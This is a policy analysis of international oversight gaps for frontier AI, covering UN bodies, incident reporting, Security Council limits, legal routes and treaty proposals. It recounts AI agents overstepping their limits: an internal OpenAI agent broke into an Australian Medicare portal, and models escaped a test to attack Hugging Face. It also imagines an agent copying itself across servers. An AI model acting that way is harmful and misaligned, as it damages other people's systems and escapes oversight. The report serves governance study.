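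Even if the risk is severe, the UN may not be the best place to reduce it. The United States and China could do more together than the other 191 members, and two governments can usually negotiate faster than 193. The two countries' understanding on AI incidents is a start.

A bilateral channel does not ensure that other countries learn when an AI agent breaches their systems. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agent breached the Australian health data portal in June, but the government did not learn of it until September. An alert between Washington and Beijing would not have reached Canberra. A shared rule would have helped, if it required developers to promptly notify any government whose systems their agents enter. States could agree on such a rule without settling whether anyone may inspect a laboratory.

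## Oversight functions that no international body performs

A duty to notify foreign governments would fill one of several gaps. As of December 2026, international bodies perform one of the seven oversight functions for frontier models, perform two in part and do not perform the other four. The table leaves out the EU, which performs several of these functions for models sold in Europe, because its powers depend on its own market and protect its own 27 members.

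| Function | Closest body | What it lacks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing evidence | Scientific Panel | Access to unpublished data, regular funding | Performed, for published evidence on civilian AI |
| Setting standards | ITU, the G7 and the network of testing institutes | Agreement on acceptable risk, power to bind developers | Partly performed |
| Testing models | Network of testing institutes | A legal right of access, China as a member | Partly performed |
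| Reporting incidents | OECD, which collects press reports, and the US–China channel | A duty on companies to report, a place for other states | Not performed |
| Verifying compliance | OECD, which publishes companies' answers to its questionnaire | Power to check the answers, promises precise enough to check | Not performed |
| Enforcing rules | Security Council | Rules to enforce, the consent of all five permanent members | Not performed |
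| Responding to emergencies | Security Council | An agreed plan, technical staff | Not performed |

The Scientific Panel can work from published evidence, but companies largely decide what gets published and when. The Panel released its brief on AI agents on 21 September, two days before the Australian prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal. OpenAI had known about the breach for more than five weeks, but there was no public account for the Panel to assess.

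There are many international standards for AI, but none limits how dangerous a model may be. The head of the ITU, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, argued in September that standards can turn broad safety commitments into practical requirements, Stokel-Walker reported. That works only if governments have agreed on what the commitments mean. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), governments and companies have no consensus on the risks, the necessary safeguards or who should set them. If two developers got the same result on a virology test, one could therefore release its model and the other hold its model back without either breaching an international standard.

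Testing is limited mainly by a lack of access to models. Britain's AI Security Institute has some of the best public testers in the world, but *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee the institute access to new models before release. It also does not guarantee any action if the institute and the company disagree about a model's safety. The institute's partners abroad have the same problem, and their network could not overrule a developer that gave access to British testers but refused it to Kenyan ones.

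Two existing tools could help with incident reports. The OECD keeps a database of AI incidents drawn from news coverage, and since 2024 the UN has kept a directory of officials whom governments can contact about a cyberattack. Both are useful only after someone who knows about an incident decides to disclose it.

The lack of verification also makes it harder for companies to slow down together. Stokel-Walker reported that Dario Amodei had called on developers to slow the pace until safety work and independent oversight catch up. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed the idea but didn't help work out the details. If the four men's companies agreed to train nothing larger than their current models for six months, no international body could check their chips or training records. Each company would have to take the others' word for it, and so would their Chinese competitors.

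The Security Council could order states to act against a developer, but there is no international rule on frontier models for it to enforce and no inspector to report a breach.

In an emergency, governments would have to improvise. If an agent copied itself to rented servers in twelve countries, each government could order its data centres to shut them down. But the agent would keep running if even one government acted slowly, and nobody has the job of telling all twelve where to look. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination noted in 2024 that emergencies call for flexible decision-making, but states have not agreed on who would decide.

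### The Medicare breach

Services Australia, a government agency, runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. On 19 June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was using internally to research medical spending broke into the agency's portal for Medicare statistics. It retrieved some non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The prime minister's office learned of the breach 92 days later.

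| Period | Length | Cause of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI had not recorded the breach, which it found in a review of past runs |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI knew and had not told Australia |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | The warning had to travel from a public inbox to the prime minister's office |

OpenAI sent its warning at 2.42 am to an address meant for tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia noticed it until the following afternoon. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government had good procedures for malicious attacks, but had not designed them to identify and respond to a novel incident of this kind.

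No rule specifically required an AI developer to tell Australia that the developer's agent had broken in. Reporting rules for cyber incidents usually place the duty on the organisation that suffers one. In Australia, operators of critical infrastructure must report the most serious incidents within 12 hours. The Parliament of Australia's *The Cyber Security Bill 2024* describes a separate duty for organisations that pay a ransom after an attack. These rules are designed for cases where the victim finds out first, but here the developer knew weeks before the victim did.

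California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but its definition of these incidents mostly concerns death, injury and catastrophic risk, and the reports go to the state's emergency office. Even if the American government had received a warning, no AI treaty required it to tell the Australian government.

To investigate, Australia could examine its own servers, but the agent's logs were on OpenAI's systems. To get them, it had to rely on the company's cooperation or open a criminal case and ask the American authorities for help. By contrast, under ICAO's rules, the country where an airliner crashes leads the investigation, and the countries that designed and built the aircraft take part and supply information. No comparable rule exists for AI agents, and no international body had the job of investigating.

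**Who could compel changes?** The American and Californian authorities had jurisdiction over OpenAI, and the EU had jurisdiction over the models OpenAI sells in Europe. Australia could have restricted OpenAI's products in its own market, but the agent that broke in was not one of those products. OpenAI changed its practices anyway. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reported that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary committee and described new internal measures. OpenAI itself judges whether those measures are adequate, unless a government with power over the company checks them.

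Australia's main remedy for the Medicare breach was publicity. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the UN and told Altman of his disappointment (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, 2026). No UN body had the task of hearing a complaint against OpenAI. The company also promised a task force in Australia to help prevent further attacks (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026).

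Legal action looked unpromising. The Australian government could have sued for damages, but it considered the direct effects minor, so there was little loss to claim. Hacking offences generally require a person who intended the intrusion, and so does the UN's convention on cybercrime, which opened for signature in 2025. OpenAI said the incident was unintentional. The company will not face criminal penalties, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which summarises Australian press reports and government statements.

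Australia plans to introduce its own AI legislation in 2027. A new regulator could penalise companies that breach safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents to the government quickly (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)). The government is also considering an offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model, which would not require proof that anyone intended the harm.

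A reporting deadline would have helped only in part. If OpenAI had been required to notify Australia within 72 hours of recording the breach, the warning would have arrived by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did but still 57 days after the break-in. Shortening the first delay, between the break-in and OpenAI recording it, would require a duty on companies to monitor their own agents. The last delay came mostly from not having the right contact, which the government can fix by giving developers a phone number that is staffed at night.

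The new law will also work better against developers with offices or customers in Australia, since a developer with neither could ignore its fines. PM&C's review recommends encouraging frontier companies to set up research and safety work in the country, explicitly to gain leverage over them. Few small countries could attract enough of that work to gain much influence.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

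The July intrusion into Hugging Face was more serious technically, but news of it spread faster because the victim noticed. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own* that Hugging Face disclosed a security breach and OpenAI identified its own models as the cause a few days later. Because Hugging Face's business is hosting AI models, it had people who could reconstruct what the agents had done. Services Australia learned of the intrusion into its portal only from OpenAI's email.

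The legal position was also simpler because both companies have their headquarters in the United States, so American police and courts could deal with the incident under ordinary law. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI without asking another government for help. The non-profit evaluator METR also carried out an independent investigation, which Australia did not get.

The incident still had an international side. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents used publicly exposed credentials belonging to other organisations. Any of these organisations might have been abroad and needed a warning. Koopman (2026), in *UK government probes OpenAI breach after 'unprecedented' hack*, reported that the British government was making its own inquiries and that there was no known earlier case of a model escaping from a test unaided to attack another company. The public did not yet know that an OpenAI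 agent had entered an Australian government portal a month earlier.

The cases suggest that notification currently depends on the victim's skill and the developer's goodwill. A well-staffed American technology company found out within days. A government agency in a rich country, whose deputy prime minister called its cyber agencies among the best in the world, did not find out for almost three months. A health ministry in a poorer country might never have found out if OpenAI had chosen to say nothing.

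### Internal deployment

Both incidents involved models that OpenAI was using internally. OpenAI wrote that a "highly capable, internal-only research model" was responsible for much of the activity against Hugging Face, during a test for which the company had disabled some safeguards. The agent in the Medicare case also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI's public models normally have.

Most international arrangements would miss models that companies are using only internally, because the arrangements begin at or shortly before release. Suppose a company uses a new model internally for six months and then gives a government 30 days' access before putting it on sale. No outsider tests the model during those six months, although it may already be writing software and browsing the internet. When the government does get access, it may receive a version with safeguards on, so its testers would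 learn little about the version that employees have been using.

OpenAI concluded that the guardrails it uses for its products would have flagged the activity against Hugging Face as unsafe, but it had not applied them to this test. A rule that covered only products would not have required OpenAI to apply them.

There are reasons to treat internal use more leniently. Researchers sometimes have to turn safeguards off to find out what a model can do, so forbidding this would make tests less informative. A company also runs far too many experiments for an outsider to approve each one; OpenAI's review of past activity covered billions of runs. But a test without safeguards needs stronger containment, which an outsider can check without studying every experiment.

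*Guardrails for growth* lists ten gaps in British law, including weak control of internal deployment, training and containment, no mandatory incident reports, and no power to halt a model. Australia is considering a duty to maintain security controls at every stage of development. Both countries would struggle to apply such rules to a laboratory in California. The Commons committee noted that companies in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models.

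Incident reporting is the easiest of the seven functions to extend to internal models. A duty to report an intrusion begins when an agent enters somebody else's system, whether or not the company sells the model. Incident reporting also doesn't require an inspector in the laboratory. But it covers only failures that reach the outside world, or near misses that the company is willing to admit.

### Five gaps in the Security Council

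On paper, the Security Council has the strongest powers of any UN body over a dangerous AI system. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*, published two weeks before the Council's meeting of 23 September, explains why it is badly placed to use them. The Center is part of New York University. Its report found five gaps:

1. The Council has no regular access to technical experts on the risks of AI.
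2. It does not consistently consider AI in its work on particular countries.
3. Its existing mechanisms struggle to establish who is responsible for AI-enabled risks.
4. It has done little to work out when AI could amount to a threat to the peace under Article 39 of the Charter.
5. It has fallen behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, such as mediation and monitoring sanctions.

The Center was mainly concerned with conflict, including AI that helps to select military targets or spread false information. The fifth gap has little to do with frontier developers. The second gap would also matter less for them, because the Council organises much of its work around countries in crisis, and a debate on Sudan, for example, would not cover a training run in Texas.

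The UN's panel of 40 experts can only partly fill the Council's gap in expertise, because resolution 79/325 excludes military AI from the Panel's work and much of what the Council needs to know is military. The Council can invite individual scientists to speak, as it did with Yoshua Bengio in September, but this doesn't give it staff who could examine an incident.

In a case like the Medicare breach, Australian analysts might trace the intrusion to a server without learning whether a spy, a criminal or a malfunctioning AI agent was behind it. The Center noted that the Council's methods suit conduct that can be attributed to identifiable actors. If OpenAI had not come forward, the Council could have done little more than hear Australia's suspicions.

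The Security Council cannot impose binding measures without a finding under Article 39, but it has interpreted the article's term "threat to the peace" broadly. In 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, although no hostile state or group had caused it. That is a helpful precedent for loss of control over an AI system, which also need not involve a hostile state. But the Ebola resolution mostly called for help, which the affected governments wanted, and did not impose binding measures under Chapter VII. Acting against an American or Chinese developer would be much more contentious.

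It is also unclear how early the Council could act. An agent shutting down hospitals in several countries would be a strong case for action. A model that had only shown in a test that it could do so would be a weaker one, even though acting then would prevent more harm. The Council has not said whether a dangerous ability is enough, how likely the harm must be, or whether it matters that the developer's government is already dealing with the risk.

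The Center preferred regular briefings, better use of existing expert groups and a clearer account of how AI relates to Article 39 of the UN Charter. It did not recommend a new Security Council body for AI, because the permanent members would not agree to one. The measures it preferred are realistic and would help the Council recognise an emergency sooner, but they would not let it inspect a company or create a majority willing to restrain one.

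### The use of AI and its supply

In his July essay for PassBlue, Gabriel Accascina criticized the UN more broadly for focusing on what he called the demand side of AI. He argued that its efforts, from UNESCO's work on ethics to the ITU's summits, treat AI as something that countries receive and then have to put to good use. He found no meaningful UN presence on the supply side, where companies build, test and release frontier models.

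Accascina argues that the UN has limited time to act. Host governments and companies are already settling who tests models and who gets them, through bilateral agreements, export controls and private schemes. Later decisions will tend to extend these arrangements, because that is easier than replacing them. If the UN waits, other countries could have no place in the system. When a reader replied that AI's effects on jobs and inequality also matter, Accascina agreed, but said governments could not deal with those effects effectively without influencing how companies design the models.

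Much of this criticism is justified. UN agencies know far more about how a farmer might use a model than about how its developer tested it. The Panel's September brief and the Council's meeting with the companies have since brought model development into UN debates, but neither gave the UN an oversight function.

Accascina underrates one effect of demand. Countries without frontier developers have leverage mainly as customers, so helping them buy AI on good terms can also affect supply. The digital rights lawyer Nighat Dad told Stokel-Walker that a few companies and host governments hold "the brakes", and that the UN can keep the rest of the world from being merely the track for the AI race. The UN can pursue this now, though it is a smaller ambition than supervising the laboratories.

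The nuclear history also supports Accascina less than he suggests. He pointed out that in 1953 the United States and the Soviet Union seemed unlikely to accept an international presence, yet the IAEA was operating four years later. He thought both had decided it was better to see what the other was doing. Early IAEA safeguards, though, mainly applied to other countries' civilian nuclear material. The precedent shows that rivals can create an agency quickly, but the superpowers did not agree to regular on-site inspections of each other's missile bases until a 1987 treaty, three decades after the IAEA began operating.

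### The case against filling the gaps at the UN

Even people who want stronger oversight may doubt that the UN should provide it, partly because the most expertise lies elsewhere. The best public testers work for national institutes, and companies know more than any government. Tony Oweke, the former adviser to Kenya's UN mission, described this imbalance to Stokel-Walker as a barrier to effective action. In 2024 the UN's own agencies recommended that the UN system invest in more detailed AI expertise. Accascina would build his evaluation unit partly from the UN's International Computing Centre, but the Centre runs computer services for UN agencies, which is poor preparation for judging whether a model can help design a virus.

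A UN body could borrow specialists for occasional studies, as the Panel did for its first report. But regular testing needs permanent staff who keep up with the newest models, and hiring them would take specialists away from national institutes. For now, the UN could do more by helping countries without testers understand the results from countries that have them.

Vetoes in the UN Security Council mainly obstruct enforcement and emergency action. In 2023, Russia questioned whether the Council should be discussing AI at all, and said that specialised forums were already holding an expert discussion that could take several years (The Express Tribune's *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks*). The Geneva Graduate Institute reviewed the Council's 2023 and 2024 debates and attributed the lack of a resolution on AI as a weapon to divisions among the permanent members. The Stimson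 Center, an American think tank, found that a cautiously worded statement on AI by four countries reflected UN members' disagreement over whether the Council should have any role in governing it.

The veto does not apply in the General Assembly or in specialised agencies. These bodies could collect incident reports or publish standards even if a permanent member objected, though they could not force an unwilling government to cooperate. The veto is therefore a strong reason not to rely on the Security Council to stop a dangerous model, but it is little reason to keep the UN from doing work that depends on consent.

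Secrecy is a bigger problem for testing and verification. Inspectors who see model weights, security arrangements or detailed biological tests become targets for spies, and UN staff come from rival states. The IAEA handles similar risks by limiting who sees confidential information, and some checks on AI could use automated monitoring. But stolen weights can be copied without limit, so one failure could undo years of work. Companies and host governments therefore have good reason to keep the most sensitive tests under national control.

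Even incident reports can be dangerous if other governments receive them before the victim has fixed the problem. OpenAI's email described a weakness in the Medicare portal that Services Australia had yet to confirm. If a UN office had immediately passed those details to 193 governments, some could have exploited the weakness before the agency repaired it. A sensible system would tell the victim first and share a summary with others after the repair.

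A separate worry is that if the UN did set rules, weak ones could undermine stricter national regulation. Suppose the UN adopted a 30-day limit for reporting incidents while Australia was preparing to require notice within three days. Companies could ask Australia to follow the international standard, and a government eager for investment might agree. Developers might also use a lenient UN certificate to resist regulators' requests for more evidence.

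Careful drafting can reduce that risk. Under the ILO's constitution, its conventions do not override national laws that treat workers better. A UN standard on AI could similarly set a minimum and expressly leave countries free to demand more. Companies could still lobby for the weaker rule, but they could not argue that international law requires it. Even a weak minimum would be an improvement for a country with no rules of its own.

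### Limiting the UN to incident sharing

The objections are weakest for incident sharing. It needs some technical staff but no right to enter a laboratory, and governments could set it up without the Security Council. It addresses a problem that national bodies cannot solve alone, and Friederike Schüür suggested that it would spare each country from building its own monitoring system.

A basic version would require developers to warn the owner of any system their agents enter, and the owner's government, within a fixed time. The UN would keep a list of contacts who can receive warnings at any hour. Once the owner had repaired the system, the developer would file a summary that other governments and researchers could read. It could cover what the agent had been doing, how it got out and how long the developer took to notice, without including passwords or instructions for repeating the attack.

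In the Australian case, this would have replaced the email to a public inbox and removed most of the 29-day gap between OpenAI learning of the breach and telling Australia. It would also have given other governments an early reason to check their own systems. Researchers could have compared the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents in August, while OpenAI was still investigating, and asked whether other companies' agents were doing similar things.

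The UN could run the register, but national law, above all American law, would have to create the duty to report. Without that duty, the register would contain only what companies volunteered. There would also be disputes about which incidents to include. An agent that reads a public web page too often is a nuisance, while a failed probe of a government server may be an important warning. Too low a threshold would overwhelm officials with trivial reports, but one based on serious damage would have excluded the Medicare breach.

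The United States may consent to this function more readily than to the others, since the Trump administration has already agreed to establish an incident channel with China. Extending the idea to other governments would not give the UN control of AI development. But Oweke thought any UN role beyond holding frank discussions would require convincing the American government, which he called "an extremely uphill task".

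## How states could create a mandate from 2027 on

States could use six legal routes to give the UN an incident register or something much stronger. The easiest routes create bodies that can only ask for cooperation. A route can bind American and Chinese developers only if both governments consent, or at least choose not to veto it. The times in the table are estimates based on past cases.

| Route | Legal step | Votes needed | Likely time | Powers it could yield |
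|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widen the Panel and the Dialogue | General Assembly resolution | Simple majority, or two thirds for budget decisions | Months to two years | Recommendations, requests for data, a negotiating role |
| New Assembly body | Resolution under Article 22 of the Charter | Same | One to two years | Incident register, inquiries, testing by invitation |
| Amend an agency's treaty | Vote of the agency's members, then ratification | Usually two thirds of those voting, then two thirds of all members | Two years to decades | A wider remit, but rarely a right of entry |
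| New treaty with its own agency | Conference, then ratification | Usually two thirds to adopt the text, then the number of ratifications it sets | Four to more than 20 years | Inspection, licensing and penalties in states that join |
| Treaty among willing states that joins the UN system later | Treaty, then an agreement with the UN | Consent of each member, later a simple majority in the Assembly | One to three years, and much longer to join the UN | The same, for fewer states |
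| Security Council order | Decision under Chapter VII | Nine of 15, with no veto | Days to months | Binding duties on every state |

### What a majority can do

Under Article 18 of the Charter, the General Assembly decides ordinary questions by a simple majority of the members present and voting, not counting abstentions. "Important questions", which include the budget and recommendations on international peace and security, need two thirds, and the Assembly can add further categories by simple majority. A resolution on AI and development therefore needs only a simple majority, but one that treats loss of control over AI as a threat to peace would need two thirds. This gives sponsors who are short of votes a reason to describe AI as a development issue.

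The Russian draft passed the Second Committee in November 2026 by a simple majority, but would have failed if a two-thirds majority had been required. EconoTimes reported 79 votes in favour (58 per cent) and 57 against, so the draft needed 69 votes to pass and would have needed 91 for two-thirds. Kommersant reported fewer abstentions, but abstentions don't affect either threshold. Committees always decide by simple majority, and the plenary vote in December will probably need no more than that.

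If the sponsors had needed a two-thirds majority, they could have reached it by persuading 12 opponents to vote yes (91 to 45), 35 abstainers to vote yes (114 to 57), or 18 opponents to abstain (79 to 39). The last may be the easiest to negotiate, because a government can abstain without endorsing anything. The February vote to appoint the Scientific Panel, 117 to two, would have met either threshold.

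A General Assembly resolution on AI would not bind the states that host frontier developers, whatever majority it passed by, because Assembly resolutions on such matters are only recommendations. The main exception is the UN budget, since Article 17 of the Charter obliges members to pay their share. The American share is 22 per cent, so if the Assembly created an AI office with a budget of $50 million a year, the United States would have to contribute $11 million a year, though it often pays late. American companies could still lawfully ignore the office.

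A narrow majority can still start treaty negotiations. In December 2019 the Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to begin drafting a cybercrime convention that Russia had proposed and most Western governments opposed. Those governments then joined the talks to influence the text, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote five years later. Supporters of an AI treaty could start negotiations the same way with about as many votes as the November draft received. But the United States did not sign the cybercrime convention when it opened for signature in 2025, and only states that ratify it will have to apply it.

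### Stronger bodies under the General Assembly

The quickest change would be for the UN General Assembly to amend resolution 79/325. It could let the Panel make recommendations, ask the Panel to collect incident reports from developers, or allow the Dialogue to negotiate a text. Under paragraph 12, the Assembly may decide whether to continue both bodies' terms of reference when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at its 82nd session, from September 2027 to September 2028.

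The Assembly can legally amend its own resolutions whenever it likes, and Tony Oweke told Stokel-Walker that any member state can introduce a new one at any time. Oweke also said that this review is the only point at which states could give the two bodies "more teeth", which may be right politically.

If states let the Panel make recommendations, it could tell governments to license large training runs, as Yoshua Bengio did in his own name at the Security Council. But some governments accept the Panel's findings partly because it gives no instructions, and if it campaigned for licensing, it would find it harder to persuade them that its evidence was neutral. Collecting incident reports carries less of that risk and would give the Panel information it now lacks.

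The other option is for the General Assembly to create a new body, since Article 22 of the Charter lets it set up any subsidiary body it considers necessary for its work. In December 2016, when vetoes had blocked the Security Council over Syria, the Assembly used this power to set up an office that collects evidence of war crimes there. The vote was 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions, and Russia argued that the Assembly had exceeded its powers. The office built up a large archive from witnesses, charities and cooperative governments, but its staff could not work inside Syria until the Assad government fell in December 2024.

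An office for AI incidents would have similar strengths and limits. After the Medicare breach, it could have examined the portal's servers at Australia's invitation, but OpenAI could have refused to share the agent's logs.

A register needs even less agreement. In 1991 the Assembly voted 150 to none to create a register of arms transfers, to which governments voluntarily report their imports and exports of tanks, warships, combat aircraft and other major weapons. It made a secretive trade more visible, although far fewer governments report now than in the early 2000s. A voluntary register of training runs would probably also suffer from low participation, since the developers with the most to hide would be the least likely to report.

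### Amending an agency's treaty

An existing agency already has staff, premises and procedures, and the IAEA also has inspectors. To extend the IAEA's work to AI, two thirds of the members voting at its General Conference would have to approve an amendment to its statute, and two thirds of all members would then have to ratify it. The amendment would apply to every member, including those that voted against it, and a member's only alternative to accepting it would be to leave. On paper, other countries could extend the IAEA's remit to data centres over the objections of both the United States and China.

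A wider IAEA statute would permit the agency's inspectors to examine data centres, but it would not oblige any government to let them in. The IAEA applies safeguards where a state has requested or accepted them. Each host state would therefore still have to sign a separate agreement on AI inspections, which is the step it is least likely to take.

Ratification can also be very slow. An amendment that IAEA members approved in 1961 entered into force 16 months later, but one they approved in 1999 to enlarge the agency's board was still far short of the necessary ratifications in 2025. Governments that leave a change in the number of board seats unratified for a quarter of a century could easily take as long to ratify inspections of their most valuable companies.

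Other agencies have further drawbacks. An amendment at the ITU needs the votes of two thirds of the delegations at a Plenipotentiary Conference and then binds only the states that ratify it. The next regular conference is due in 2030. Amending the founding treaties of UNESCO or the WHO would probably not affect the United States, because it is leaving UNESCO and has given notice that it will withdraw from the WHO.

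### How long a new treaty takes

President Eisenhower proposed an atomic energy agency to the General Assembly on 8 December 1953. The Assembly endorsed the idea unanimously a year later. Eight states began drafting a statute, and the group later grew to 12, including the Soviet Union. A conference of 81 states approved the statute in October 1956, and it entered into force on 29 July 1957. The process took three years and almost eight months. At the same pace, an AI agency proposed in January 2027 would exist by about August 2030.

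*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes that states expanded the IAEA's mandate under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The treaty entered into force in 1970, and in 1971 the agency settled its standard terms for inspecting all of a country's nuclear material. States took less than four years to create the agency but more than 17 to agree on these wider inspections.

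The treaty on marine life in the high seas took far longer. The Assembly set up a working group in 2004, formal negotiations began in 2018, and governments adopted the text in June 2023. AZERTAC's *UN 'high seas' treaty clears ratification threshold* reported that the treaty reached the required 60 ratifications in September 2025. This allowed it to enter into force in January 2026, more than 21 years after the Assembly set up the working group. Collecting the ratifications took 27 months, longer than the IAEA's founders took to write their statute after the Assembly endorsed the agency.

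The IAEA went faster partly because few states drafted its statute and both superpowers came to want the agency. The statute also needed only 18 ratifications, including at least three from a list of five leading nuclear countries. Negotiators of an AI treaty would also have to choose which states must join before it takes effect. If they name the United States and China, either could block the treaty by not ratifying it. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 named states. It is still not in force, and the United States and China are among the states that have signed but not ratified it.

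If the negotiators don't require ratification by the states that host frontier developers, the treaty may take effect without them. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty that bans nuclear weapons. It took effect in January 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined, and it has not led to the removal of any warheads. Supporters hope it will make the weapons less acceptable over time. A comparable AI treaty might influence public opinion in the same way, but it would not require any frontier developer to change its plans.

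American ratification is itself difficult because the Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, which means 67 if all 100 vote. A president can avoid this vote by making an executive agreement, but the next president can withdraw from it more easily.

States could save time by agreeing on the easy parts first. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general convention on shared aims, with separate protocols for urgent problems. Its safety protocol would leave low-risk AI alone and require licences for higher-risk systems. Only a joint international laboratory could build very high-risk systems, and nobody could build extremely dangerous ones until adequate safeguards existed. Governments protected the ozone layer in two similar steps, with a general convention in 1985 and a protocol limiting specific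 chemicals in 1987. However, many of those chemicals had cheap substitutes, and frontier AI has none that its developers would accept.

### What recent proposals would require

*Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), a study of AI and international law, found no political appetite for "anything remotely as elaborate as" the IAEA. But researchers have kept drafting treaties, and the newest are much more specific than the designs from 2023.

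The most detailed proposal is a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition open to every country. At first, only those two governments would sit and vote on its executive council, which would give them more power than they have at the UN. A technical body would coordinate compliance checks.

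The duties depend on the size of a training run. Runs of more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. In 2023, Trager and colleagues suggested that developers might need a licence at 10²⁴ operations. By Scher and colleagues' figures, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many, so the ban would have covered it.

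Nobody could keep computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, they would take 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and about five years to reach the level at which training is banned. A small hidden cluster could therefore break the rule on approval fairly quickly, but training a banned model in a reasonable time would require a much larger cluster, which is harder to hide.

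Like any fixed threshold, the limit would weaken as methods improved. Scher and colleagues cited an estimate that efficiency triples each year. At that rate, a training run just below the limit in three years would match one of 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations today, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They would therefore also prohibit research that advances general AI capabilities, though they acknowledged that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The prohibition would also be hard to defend in American courts, which strongly protect publishing.

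To verify compliance, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant hardware controls. Intelligence agencies would look for undeclared chips using supply-chain records, electricity data and whistleblower reports. Research is harder to check because it leaves no stockpile to count. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, among other methods, since they think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it.

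*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists several facts that matter for inspectors, including researchers' need for computing power to test their ideas, the scarcity of leading experts, and the likely automation of AI research. The first two help an inspector. Automation would make interviews less useful, because a company whose AI agents do the research has fewer people who know about it. But those agents would also need a great deal of computing power, so data centre records would become more important.

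*International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a less drastic approach, in which developers could exceed a computing threshold if they accepted audits of their models, security and internal governance. National AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if they found the risk unacceptable. The institutes in the existing testing network would first need to be given that power.

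**Ending the agreement.** Governments will hesitate to accept a computing limit if they can't tell when it will end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studied older arms and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. He recommends that an AI treaty run for a fixed period and that an organisation be created at the start. After that period, the organisation would specify when developers can safely go further, and the parties would then raise the limit in stages.

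A party could withdraw sooner in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke based that figure on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took around four months. If a country outside the treaty began building one, the parties would have time to respond. Four months is short for an international agreement but slightly longer than the three months in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Easy withdrawal makes states more willing to join a treaty but less able to rely on each other's commitments.

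**If the United States or China stays out.** Finke assumed that China and all NATO members, including the United States, would sign, and considered only non-signatories with much less capacity. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

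The coalition proposed by Scher and colleagues would deny chips to countries that refused to join, and could impose sanctions or disrupt a dangerous project. These measures might work against a small state, but they would be far less credible against the United States, whose companies design most of the leading AI chips, or China, which can make its own. Disrupting a project in a nuclear-armed country would also be dangerous. In practice, such a treaty needs both the US and Chinese governments from the beginning, and Scher and colleagues accept that neither is worried enough yet.

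They therefore suggest starting with transparency and other measures to build confidence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* also divides the path to an agency into stages:

1. National institutes test the newest models.
2. The institutes build a network for sharing data and testing together.
3. Governments agree on safeguards at the AI summits.
4. The network checks whether companies follow them.
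5. Auditors try out inspections of data centres, including whether anyone has tampered with monitoring features on the chips.

By late 2026 the first two stages were partly in place, but the later summits had moved away from safeguards. The fifth stage can begin before the others are complete. If its government allowed it, a single company could invite foreign auditors to one data centre as an experiment, and negotiators would learn which checks work before writing them into a treaty.

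### Starting with willing states

A few governments can set up an organisation by treaty without asking the UN, and link it to the UN later. The Economic and Social Council negotiates the link under Articles 57 and 63 of the Charter, and the General Assembly approves it by a simple majority. The organisation's own members must also agree. The International Organization for Migration began outside the UN in 1951 and joined the UN system in 2016. The link brings recognition and closer cooperation, but it gives an organisation no authority over states that have not joined it.

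WAICO shows how quickly states can take the first step. China proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its treaty a year later. China had ratified the treaty by November 2026, according to a foreign ministry briefing reported in *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026). The ministry's spokesman said the organisation had 38 founding members and would focus on practical cooperation and building capacity in the Global South. If WAICO later joined the UN system with those aims, the UN would gain a training body without inspectors.

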